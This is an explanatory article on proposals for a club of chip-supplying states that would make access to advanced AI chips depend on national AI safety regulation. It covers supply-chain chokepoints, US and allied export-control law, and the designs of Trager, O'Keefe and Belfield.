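# Clubs of chip-supplying states as the binding core of international AI governance

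## What is a club of chip-supplying states?

A club of chip-supplying states is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence (AI) internationally. A handful of governments control steps in making advanced AI chips, the data-centre processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run the most capable AI models. Under the proposal, these governments would agree on common terms of supply and let the chips go only to countries whose AI rules meet a shared safety standard. Most other AI policy, such as privacy law, would stay with national governments and with forums that any state can join.

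No such club exists. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that ten countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026, under the US-led Pax Silica initiative. The declaration sets up working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

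*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "club approach" for making access to cutting-edge chips depend on adherence to an oversight scheme. It credits the approach to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which suggested that states stop exporting specialised chips to any country whose AI oversight an international body had not certified.

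### Why chips

Compute, short for computing power, is one of three technical inputs to an AI model, along with data and algorithms. Training a model means running an algorithm over a very large body of data. Training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes tens of thousands of chips working together. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that reached 10^26 operations. According to Heim and colleagues, a run of that size would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Using the trained model also requires chips, though running a single copy takes far fewer than training does.

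The core argument of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is that a regulator can find, count and withhold compute. Large clusters occupy industrial buildings that can cover several football fields, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and only one customer can use it at a time. Data and algorithms can't be controlled this way. Once someone has published a method, others can copy it at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips also come from very few firms, partly because entering the industry is expensive. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

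A government that controls chips can influence who builds new frontier models, but it has much less influence over who uses existing ones. Sastry and colleagues point out that people can run copies of a finished model on fairly little compute, and that thieves can steal the files that contain it.

### Public goods and free-riders

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Protection from a catastrophic AI accident is close to a pure public good. If frontier developers everywhere take care, every country is safer, including those that did nothing to make this happen.

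That invites free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. Suppose most states require expensive safety tests before a developer may release a powerful model, and one state does not. Developers move there. The lax state gains investment and jobs and still benefits from other states' caution, while the whole world bears the added risk. Heim and colleagues compare this with Ireland's use of low corporate tax to attract multinational companies. If enough governments reason the same way, the strict ones come under pressure to relax their rules too.

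Chips, by contrast, are private goods, because a supplier can withhold them from one buyer and sell them to another. The club would deny chips to states that refuse to help provide the public good of global safety. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for climate policy, with tariffs as the penalty. A small state gets nearly the same amount of global safety whether or not it regulates its own developers, so safety hardly affects its decision. With the club in place, the decision would depend mainly on whether access to chips is worth more to the state than what it would lose by regulating, including investment that lax rules would have attracted.

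States can already withhold chips through export controls, which are laws that require a firm to get a government licence before it sends listed goods, software or know-how abroad, and sometimes before a foreign buyer may pass them on. The United States acted alone in the most ambitious use of these controls for AI, the "diffusion rule" of January 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule sorted the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries that could get no chips, and a large middle group. President Trump's administration withdrew it in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect. Other states have little reason to rebuild their own laws around a rule that one government can write and then drop four months later. This is one reason supporters of a club want the commitment to be mutual.

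### A small core in a larger system

Political scientists call cooperation among a few countries "minilateralism". *New Multilateralism* (2021) traces the term to the political economist Miles Kahler in 1992, but the journalist Moisés Naím made it popular. His 2009 essay *Minilateralism*, in the magazine Foreign Policy, defined it as bringing to the table "the smallest possible number of countries" that can have the largest possible effect on a problem. He called this the magic number and put it at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. Under his proposal, any country willing to follow the founders' rules could join later.

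Universal bodies, at the other end, are open to every state. The example writers on AI cite most often is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 members. ICAO sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each state oversees its airlines, but it relies on states to enforce the standards. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of them, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues took this division of labour as a model for AI. With chips the order would probably be reversed, since the states able to enforce a standard would organise first and wide membership would come later, if at all.

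The result would be a narrow core of binding rules on the supply of chips and the few safety requirements attached to it, with each country keeping its own AI law outside the core. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a 2026 comparison, found that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms and diverge in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define which models their rules cover, only the European Union and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a measurable property of the model. A core does not need the twenty to converge first, but it does need a threshold that everyone measures in the same way, and most of these jurisdictions have yet to write one.

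Scholars use the term "regime complex" for such a patchwork, in which overlapping institutions govern one subject and nobody is in charge of the whole. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that few analysts had worked through what a regime complex would mean for AI.

### The argument and its critics

The case for a club of chip-supplying states has four parts. With few suppliers, agreement is easier. The suppliers can enforce their agreements because they control the supply of chips. Other states join to get access to chips, and those outside the core still have a voice through wider bodies around the club. Critics tend to accept some of these claims and reject others.

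Those who doubt that the suppliers share an interest also deny that small numbers make agreement easy. Even five governments can deadlock if the costs fall unevenly, as they would here. Heim and colleagues warn that the approach could significantly affect the US semiconductor industry, whose firms would have to turn away paying customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours tying chip exports to safety conditions but calls winning over manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC the hard part. One member would also be much stronger than the rest. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), one of the main proposals for a club, O'Keefe expects the allies to want procedures that check the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful members.

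Technical sceptics question whether the controls can be enforced. Buyers can smuggle chips, and a country that loses its supply has a strong incentive to build its own industry. Developers may also need fewer chips over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that took 60,000 chips would take 6,000 two years later and 600 two years after that, and 600 chips are far easier to hide. The usual reply is that the newest and least understood models will still need the largest clusters. This is a fair reply for risks that appear first in those models, but it does not address a capability that is dangerous in itself and needs less compute every year.

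Other critics accept that the club could withhold chips but doubt that outsiders would respond by joining. Heim and colleagues observe that India, Japan and Britain were all exploring ways to expand their own computing capacity, which could weaken their interest in common rules. O'Keefe expects competition from China, which may offer technological aid with fewer conditions. Ho and colleagues think that a club of like-minded countries would reach decisions more easily but might find it harder to enlist other countries later. O'Keefe proposes attracting outsiders through benefit sharing, meaning subsidised models, computing capacity or cash for states that accept the rules. He recognises that a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received.

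The last objection is about legitimacy. Naím conceded that excluded countries would call minilateral deals undemocratic, but answered that gridlock was worse. Within days, *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), on the law blog Opinio Juris, argued that he and other commentators had almost entirely ignored questions of legality and norms. In the case of chips, the objection is that a country with a seat in a United Nations forum could only comment on terms the suppliers had already settled. Some supporters would address this in the design of the core itself. Trager and colleagues want states without frontier developers on the governing board, and O'Keefe wants the likely recipients of benefits to help shape the package from the beginning. With either change, the founders would lose some of the speed that made a small group attractive.

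Some of the objections are more serious than others. If the suppliers cannot enforce their terms, access to chips is no longer a reward, and the rest of the argument fails. If the wider bodies turn out to have no real power, the club might still work for a time, though many of the states subject to its terms would resent it.

### What the club is not

A club of chip-supplying states differs from an embargo on one rival, usually China, because an excluded state can get in by changing its AI rules. People often confuse the two. Both use the same licences and customs checks, and O'Keefe says his scheme could at first look much like a new export-control regime. Another Carnegie Endowment (2024) article uses the word "club" in a different sense, describing a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI technology inside "a small club of U.S. allies". That strategy aims to deny outsiders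 the technology, not to change how they regulate it, so it offers them no such way in. Current diplomacy leans towards admitting countries based on loyalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported on a draft US letter warning 35 countries that had signed American AI statements that they could not also join China's AI framework. A safety club would judge governments by how they supervise their developers, and could in principle admit one that had signed both.

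A club also differs from a treaty that is open to all from the start. Every state may help write such a treaty, and its strength depends on how many sign. A club's founders write the terms first and rely on what they can withhold. Some designs fit neither description. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a deal between the United States and China that then widens to the world, and would monitor every set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Suppliers could not enforce that scheme by refusing sales, because a great many clusters of that size already exist, so governments would have to find the chips inside their own borders.

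The club's members would decide who may buy chips and on what conditions, while their companies went on competing. This differs from a joint project to build AI, which needs a budget, a laboratory and an agreement about who owns the resulting model. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" to govern the supply of chips and, as a separate institution, an allied public-private partnership to develop AI. States could set up either without the other. They could also connect the two. For example, Ho and colleagues suggest that a jointly run project could offer its technology to countries that agree to regulate their own developers more strictly.

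## Which states control the supply of advanced AI chips?

Companies from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany do most of the work that goes into an advanced AI chip. At a few steps, one firm supplies the whole world, so its government could halt the step alone. A step with so few suppliers that one firm or government can stop it is called a chokepoint. At other steps, two or three firms compete, and a government that blocked sales might only send the buyer to a rival abroad.

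### From design to data centre

A flagship chip contains 50 to 200 billion transistors, far too many to place by hand, so engineers use design software to lay out the circuits and check that a factory can make them. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA above 85 percent. Synopsys and Cadence are American. Siemens EDA has a German owner but grew out of an American company, Mentor Graphics. The market for individual tasks is even more concentrated. One Synopsys program has over 90 percent of the market for checking a chip's timing, and chip factories require customers to use particular programs for such checks. Most customers now rent the software and lose access when they stop paying, so a ban on renewals would soon cut them off.

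The leading designers of AI chips are American: Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, along with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which design chips for their own data centres. These firms leave the manufacturing to others.

The factory uses light to print the design onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Almost all materials absorb EUV light, so the machines steer it with mirrors, which ASML developed with the German firm Zeiss. Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of optics, according to a summary of ASML's annual report on the blog longform.social. Germany therefore also holds a chokepoint in the supply of EUV machines. Makers of processors and of memory chips both buy these machines, and ASML's total sales reached €32.7 billion in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*. For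 coarser layers, factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also make.

Between rounds of printing, other machines deposit thin films, etch them away and inspect the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan are the leading makers of these machines. Japan is strongest in materials. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are the largest makers of wafers, with rivals in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Japanese firms also make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that records the printed pattern.

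Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It took 75 percent of contract chipmakers' revenue worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market-research firm Counterpoint Research, compared with 6 percent for South Korea's Samsung and 5 percent for China's SMIC. IDC (2026), which defines the industry more broadly, expects TSMC's share to be 44 percent in 2026. Both figures cover all types of chips, and TSMC's lead in AI chips is larger, since it makes the main ones for Nvidia, AMD and Google.

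TSMC has technical rivals. Intel and Samsung both brought products of the newest "2-nanometre" generation to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Intel's was a laptop processor and Samsung's was a phone processor. AI chips are much larger, so the same density of defects ruins a larger share of them. Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung still has to raise the proportion of its 2-nanometre chips that work before it can win many orders.

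To get data fast enough, an AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung's sales were $8.7 billion in the third quarter and SK Hynix's were $7.6 billion. Which of the two leads makes little difference to a club of chip-supplying states, because both companies are South Korean.

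The last step in making the chips is packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a base that connects them. TSMC also leads in packaging, and IDC reports that the company has raised the capacity target for its main packaging method to 125,000 wafers a month. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States also package advanced chips. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the finished chips into machines for data centres.

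Many more countries take part in the chip supply chain. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more. But most of those suppliers have competitors, so a club could manage without their governments.

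### Where one refusal is enough

Making AI chips requires every step in the supply chain, so a club can stop a would-be producer if all the suppliers at just one step refuse to sell. For each step, the table lists the sellers that would remain if only the leading state refused.

| Step | Leading state | Who could sell instead |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States | No one with a full set of tools for the newest chips |
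| EUV machines | Netherlands | No one |
| EUV optics | Germany | No one |
| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | United States | Japan, for many machines |
| Wafers and photoresist | Japan | Taiwan, Germany and South Korea for wafers; few for the best photoresist |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | South Korea and the United States, in much smaller volume |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | The United States, with under a fifth of the market |
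| Packaging | Taiwan | The United States and South Korea, in part |

A ban on selling chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect than a ban on selling chips. A factory that already has EUV machines can keep using them, so a Dutch ban on new sales would limit its growth well before it cut its output. A ban on spare parts and repairs would affect output sooner. The MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would restrict support for equipment already in Chinese factories as well as sales of advanced DUV machines, as EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reported.

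Market shares by company also don't show where the factories are, which can matter a great deal for export controls. Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, and TSMC has a plant in Arizona. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chipmaking chemicals. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal and defeated the purpose of the controls. A chemical plant is far easier to move than ASML's assembly halls, so firms at the narrowest chokepoints would find it harder to avoid controls this way.

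### If one state stays out

Suppose the other supplier states form the club, while one state stays out and sells to anybody. Leave US law aside for the moment.

If the Netherlands stays out of the club, a country with no chip industry gains almost nothing, because an EUV machine is useless without a factory, experienced engineers and many other tools, most of which come from club members. But China already has factories and engineers. With EUV machines it could make better chips in larger numbers, and after some years the club would have much less to withhold from it. Germany could prevent this by forbidding Zeiss to supply ASML, but then the club's own chipmakers would get no new machines either.

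South Korea could undermine the club sooner if it stayed outside. Samsung can fabricate processors, make memory and package the two together, so an excluded country with its own chip design could order finished AI chips from Samsung alone. Samsung could supply fewer chips than TSMC, and they would probably be worse. An excluded country that had its own processors could buy just the memory from South Korea. Micron's refusal to sell would hardly matter, because suppliers outside the club would hold more than four-fifths of the memory market.

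Japan's absence would weaken the club mostly because customers whom Applied Materials and Lam Research had to turn away would buy many of their machines from a Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron. These customers still couldn't get EUV lithography machines, and Japan couldn't sell them leading-edge processors of its own, at least until Rapidus, a government-backed start-up, can make them in quantity. The lost sales would give the American toolmakers a good argument for asking Washington to drop the rules.

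So a hold-out's importance depends on whom the club wants to exclude. South Korea matters most if that target wants finished chips within a year or two, and the Netherlands matters most if it wants to make its own. In all three cases, the hold-out would still depend on American technology, and the United States has a law that lets it exploit this dependence.

### How US law covers chips made abroad

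Export controls normally apply to goods that leave a country's territory, but the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that have never been in the United States. It is a family of rules, of which the consultancy Timewell (2026) counts eleven. Each combines a test of how a product was made with a test of where it is going or who will use it.

A product can meet the manufacturing test in two main ways. It may be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or it may come from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. For example, a Taiwanese factory might use American machines to etch the wafers for an AI chip ordered by a buyer in China. Using those machines is enough to bring the chip under US law. If the chip is fast enough to be on the control list and the seller knows it's going to China, the seller needs a licence from the US Commerce Department,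 even if every person and company involved is foreign.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended US authority to certain foreign chipmaking machines that contain a chip made with American tools. The bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, found such tools so common that it presumes every chip in the world was made with at least one. A single ordinary chip can therefore be enough to bring a Dutch or Japanese machine under US export controls.

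The bureau exempted equipment shipped from a list of countries that belong to the older export-control agreements and have their own legal power to control the machines. It offered the same treatment to any other country that adopts equivalent controls, which is already a form of conditional access, with the US government setting the conditions. According to Timewell, Japan is exempt under the equipment rules but not under the rule for advanced AI chips. South Korea was not exempt when CSIS wrote, but could become exempt by matching the US controls.

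The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to show progress in aligning their controls on chipmaking equipment. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply the rule to their firms, although a national security waiver could allow more time for talks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The bill's Senate sponsor gives the same account and presents the bill as a way to make controls uniform among allies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that in early December 2026 Congress was trying to attach the bill to the annual defence act and pass it before the holidays.

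The rule partly solves a club's hold-out problem, because Washington could forbid ASML, Samsung or Tokyo Electron to supply an excluded country even if their own governments allowed it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology as the penalties for defying such an order. Washington would find it awkward to cut ASML off from American technology, because Intel, Micron and TSMC's plant in Arizona all need its machines. The rule can stop a foreign firm from selling, but it can't make an allied government supervise its AI developers, and no ally has a comparable way to hold the United States to the club's terms. Foreign firms that resent the rule can also gradually replace American parts. After the 2022 controls, a US official said that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

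### What allied governments can do themselves

Allies that wanted to join could use export-control powers they already have. CSIS found that they can generally require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, even without an international agreement to do so. The European Union cannot impose such a requirement on its members, but Article 9 of its 2021 export-control regulation lets each member state control additional goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government relied on this article for its 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment. Also in 2023, Japan used a 1949 foreign-trade law to control 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

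Allies' export-control powers are narrower than Washington's in other respects. According to CSIS, no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU and its members have no list of foreign companies to which sales require a licence, and Japan's list covers only firms connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allies also do not restrict their citizens from helping foreign chip factories in the way the United States does, so a Dutch or Japanese engineer may be free to do work that US rules forbid Americans to do. South Korea and Taiwan have other laws that achieve some of the same effect.

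Most allied controls grew out of agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a decision. Adding an item to its lists can take up to three years, and its founding document rules out targeting any particular state. That rule is a serious obstacle to controls aimed at China, but it might be less of one for a safety club, which would apply the same test to every country. A government could put AI chips on its national list, require a licence for every destination and grant licences only for certified countries. It is uncertain whether "public security" in EU law would cover refusing a licence because the buyer's country regulates AI badly, and no government has tried it.

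CSIS concludes that allies have lagged behind US controls because of limited enforcement capacity and willingness as well as missing legal powers. The Dutch and Japanese cases support this, since both governments acted under existing laws once they decided to.

### Taiwan

Any club of chip-supplying states would need Taiwan, but Taiwan could not sign the club's founding treaty as other members would. Only about a dozen states recognise it. It lost China's seat at the United Nations to the government in Beijing in 1971, and Beijing has since kept it out of most organisations and treaties that are open only to states.

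Taiwan can do most of what a club would ask of it domestically. It runs its own licensing system and already limits what its citizens and companies may do for China's chip industry. According to CSIS, allies have no controls on advanced chips that apply to China as a whole, though Taiwan is a partial exception. A promise from Taipei to follow the club's rules could therefore be effective without being a treaty. But Taiwan lacks a secure way to vote on those rules, bring a complaint or receive inspectors from an international body.

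Diplomats have worked around Taiwan's disputed statehood before. Taiwan has belonged to the World Trade Organization since 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have access to its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States that dates from 1971. Either could serve as a model. Trager and colleagues' scheme would certify jurisdictions, a term that covers Taiwan without settling whether it is a state. The trade model would give Taiwan a seat, while the nuclear model would leave it dependent on Washington to speak for it. That would be a large concession for Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. Any solution would also have to survive Beijing's objections, which would carry more weight if the club hoped to admit China one day.

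### Few firms, several governments

Belfield writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. He takes this concentration as one reason to think that the kinds of institutions used to govern nuclear technology could work for AI.

The comparison still describes the firms well. Two years after he made it, EUV lithography machines still come from one supplier and high-bandwidth memory from three large ones. It's also a fair argument about enforcement, because inspectors can check one company's order book more easily than the order books of 59 companies.

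Concentrated supply can make agreement among governments harder. If only one firm makes a machine, the lost sales from a refusal fall on one country, and that country knows the others cannot proceed without it. No government loses much by refusing to sell a valve that dozens of firms in many countries make. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, 葉 reports, and JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act could cut the company's 2028 revenue by a tenth. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The outlet is Chinese state media and has reason to play up the dispute, but 葉 also reports that the Dutch government rejects the bill as overreach. The Dutch foreign minister said that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls.

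CNAS describes the difficulty as a coordination problem, in which even allies that share Washington's long-term worry do not want to be the first to give up the Chinese market. A club could help, since a binding agreement could let everyone move together. But the Dutch government also insists on making its own export decisions, and it would have to give up some of that freedom even in a club.

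## What have the main proposals asked of members and outsiders?

Three proposals from 2023 and 2024 set out how much control over its exports a government would give up and what it would get in return. Under all three, a country's access to AI technology would depend on how it regulates its own developers. They differ on who should decide that a country has fallen short, which matters because that decision would cut off the country's access.

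### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO), modelled partly on the aviation agency ICAO. The organisation would set minimum standards for frontier AI and certify countries rather than companies for meeting them. A country would earn its certificate by putting the standards into its own law and showing that it can enforce them. Assessors would look at results as well as statutes. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already tests countries this way on eleven outcomes.

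Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system that a certified country might run. A developer would need a licence for any model that took more than about 10^24 operations to train, and would have to describe the project to the regulator beforehand. Firms that train on that scale would need a licence of their own, which would depend partly on their security. Data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips would also need a licence, and their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Belfield, so the threshold would have covered models trained with more than a twentieth of that computing power. Trager and colleagues limited the system to civilian AI, leaving out what states build for their armed forces and intelligence services, because they expected arms control to be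 slower and harder.

Under the proposal, national regulators would deal with the firms so that international inspectors would not have to. States with leading developers worry that such inspectors would learn technical secrets and pass them to rivals. A country that could not afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms as a service, but it would still have to punish violations itself.

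Outsiders would lose access to markets, because members would refuse to import goods made with any help from an uncertified country's AI. To sell abroad, a carmaker might have to know which AI models its suppliers' engineers had used to write the brake software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. Members would also have the option of refusing to export chips to uncertified countries. A country would then need a certificate to receive chips, but Washington could still turn down a certified buyer for other reasons.

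For a club of chip-supplying states, the optional chip ban is more useful than the import ban because it needs only the few governments that control the chokepoints in chip supply. The strength of an import ban depends on the size of the members' combined markets, so most large economies would have to take part.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a very partial consensus would be enough to start, "perhaps beginning with just a few major players". A group that can go ahead alone also has more bargaining power in wider talks, because a reluctant government can no longer block progress by refusing to agree.

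### Making enforcement the default

Most international agreements leave punishment to whichever parties are willing to carry it out. When one party breaks the rules, each of the others wants it punished but would rather not give up its own sales there. The free-riding problem that affects safety therefore affects enforcement too, as each party waits for another to act and the violation often goes unpunished.

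As a remedy, Trager and colleagues propose making the trade bans a condition of certification. Every member would have to pass a law banning its firms from trading in the listed AI goods with uncertified countries. If a country lost its certificate, the bans would apply to it without any new decision. A member that kept trading with it would be breaking the standards and could lose its own certificate. Governments that wanted to spare the offender would have to agree to change the rules, so the difficulty of collective action would fall on those who want to stop enforcement.

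A hypothetical example shows why this might work. Suppose a member sells $5 billion of chips a year to a country that has just lost its certificate, and $50 billion to the other members. Under an ordinary treaty, it can keep the $5 billion by ignoring the ban. Under this design, ignoring the ban puts the $50 billion at risk, so the member enforces it. But if the offender bought $30 billion and the remaining members bought $25 billion, the seller would lose less by leaving the agreement than by enforcing the ban. Its departure would shrink the remaining market and make it more tempting for the next member to leave.

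Trager and colleagues write that if a key state left, it could set off a cascade that would end the agreement or reduce it to a weaker version, which merely asks members to restrict trade. The departure of a few large markets might be enough. They also expect the strict version to need more political will at the start. In its favour, they cite maritime safety rules, some of which work in a similar way, and a finding by Hoffman and colleagues (2022) that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

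If losing a certificate automatically triggers the bans, a government that wants to protect a trading partner will shift its pressure to the people who issue certificates. Assessors may hesitate to make a finding against a large economy if they know that doing so could break up the agreement.

### Chips for Peace

"Chips for Peace", O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, would require members to make three commitments, on safety regulation, benefit sharing and nonproliferation. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most states willing to accept all three commitments could join. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology under international control.

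Members would hold frontier AI on their territory to common safety standards that deal only with catastrophic risks. If tests showed that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, the agreement would not apply to it, and each member could decide how to treat it. Governments would monitor the largest customers of cloud-computing companies to identify the relevant developers. The states that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with members in poorer regions. Members would work together to keep high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members by controlling exports of chips and perhaps of cloud computing and trained models.

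O'Keefe argues that each commitment makes the others easier to keep. Benefit sharing compensates countries for the business they lose to regulation. Export controls protect members from outsiders with lax rules, which might otherwise build the dangerous systems that members have agreed not to build, and also give those outsiders a reason to join. Without benefit sharing, a country with no AI industry would gain little from joining beyond permission to buy chips.

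O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Instead, a central organisation would write standards, and members would put them into national law. Its experts would inspect members, and members would evaluate each other. Less formally, the most influential states would use intelligence, diplomacy and law enforcement beyond their borders to find and correct lapses. A country that still failed to comply would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe describes no milder formal penalty, such as a smaller allowance of chips, so members might tolerate a good deal of non-compliance before expelling anyone.

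O'Keefe acknowledges the plan's weaknesses. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them has greater drawbacks. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and nobody knows whether inspectors could check compliance with AI rules at a price states would accept. The plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith, but governments might instead build frontier systems themselves or regulate a national champion leniently for security reasons. It is also unclear who would pay for the central organisation.

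*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a reply in Harvard Law School's JOLT Digest, supports the plan but asks what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology, since recipients might give nothing back or even use it against the United States. Its author answers that China could otherwise make the first offer and build an alliance around it. She would invite countries that could one day make their own chips, even if they are not fully like-minded, because excluding them might produce a rival coalition. By that test, China would be among the first countries to invite, although she does not draw that conclusion.

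### A Secure Chips Agreement

In a paper written in 2024 and posted in 2025, Belfield proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency (IAIA) would develop standards, which he calls safeguards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, supplier states would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly forbids its parties to export nuclear material to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

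The restriction would cover very few products. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in an earlier paper that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. He thinks withholding them would be effective because new generations appear so quickly that a country relying on stockpiled chips would soon be unable to compete at the frontier.

He would build the agreement in four phases:

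1. Manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Whoever holds a chip is responsible for it until the next holder takes over. If it goes missing, investigators know whom to ask. Random audits test whether the registry is accurate.
3. Members require security features on the chips themselves, such as a check on location or a mechanism that slows the chip down unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run.
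4. Members withhold large quantities of chips from any state that does not take part in the agency.

Only the last phase creates a club that trades access for safety rules. The earlier phases would tighten existing export controls whether or not the last one followed. Belfield counts this as an advantage, because governments can take useful steps now and put off the larger decision for years. But a government could also stop after three phases, having strengthened its embargo without offering access to the countries under it.

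Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and methods that need less compute. It could also attract the complaint that poorer states make about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it allows some countries a dangerous technology and denies it to others. Big buyers without strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent the limits. He replies that export controls already create most of these problems, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access, since members could reassess a country that came into compliance.

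That reply is weaker for China, the most important case. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. If chips go only to countries that take part in the agency, and China is shut out, it cannot regain access by changing its own rules. The allies would first have to admit it or let the agency assess a non-member.

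### Who judges compliance

The table compares the three designs.

| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Any willing group, perhaps a few major players | The United States and democratic allies | The main chip-supplying states, all US partners |
| Entry condition | Adequate laws and enforcement; in the strict version, trade bans as well | Acceptance of all three commitments | Compliance with the agency's safeguards |
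| What members withhold | Access to their markets; optionally chips | Chips and frontier models, perhaps cloud computing | Large quantities of the most advanced chips |
| Judge of compliance | The IAIO | The club's own organisation, fellow members and, informally, the strongest states | The IAIA, a separate agency |
| Route back in | A new certificate | O'Keefe gives none | Reassessment once the state complies |
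| Place of China | Eligible like any other state | Open question; its own chip industry may make admission necessary | Probably outside |

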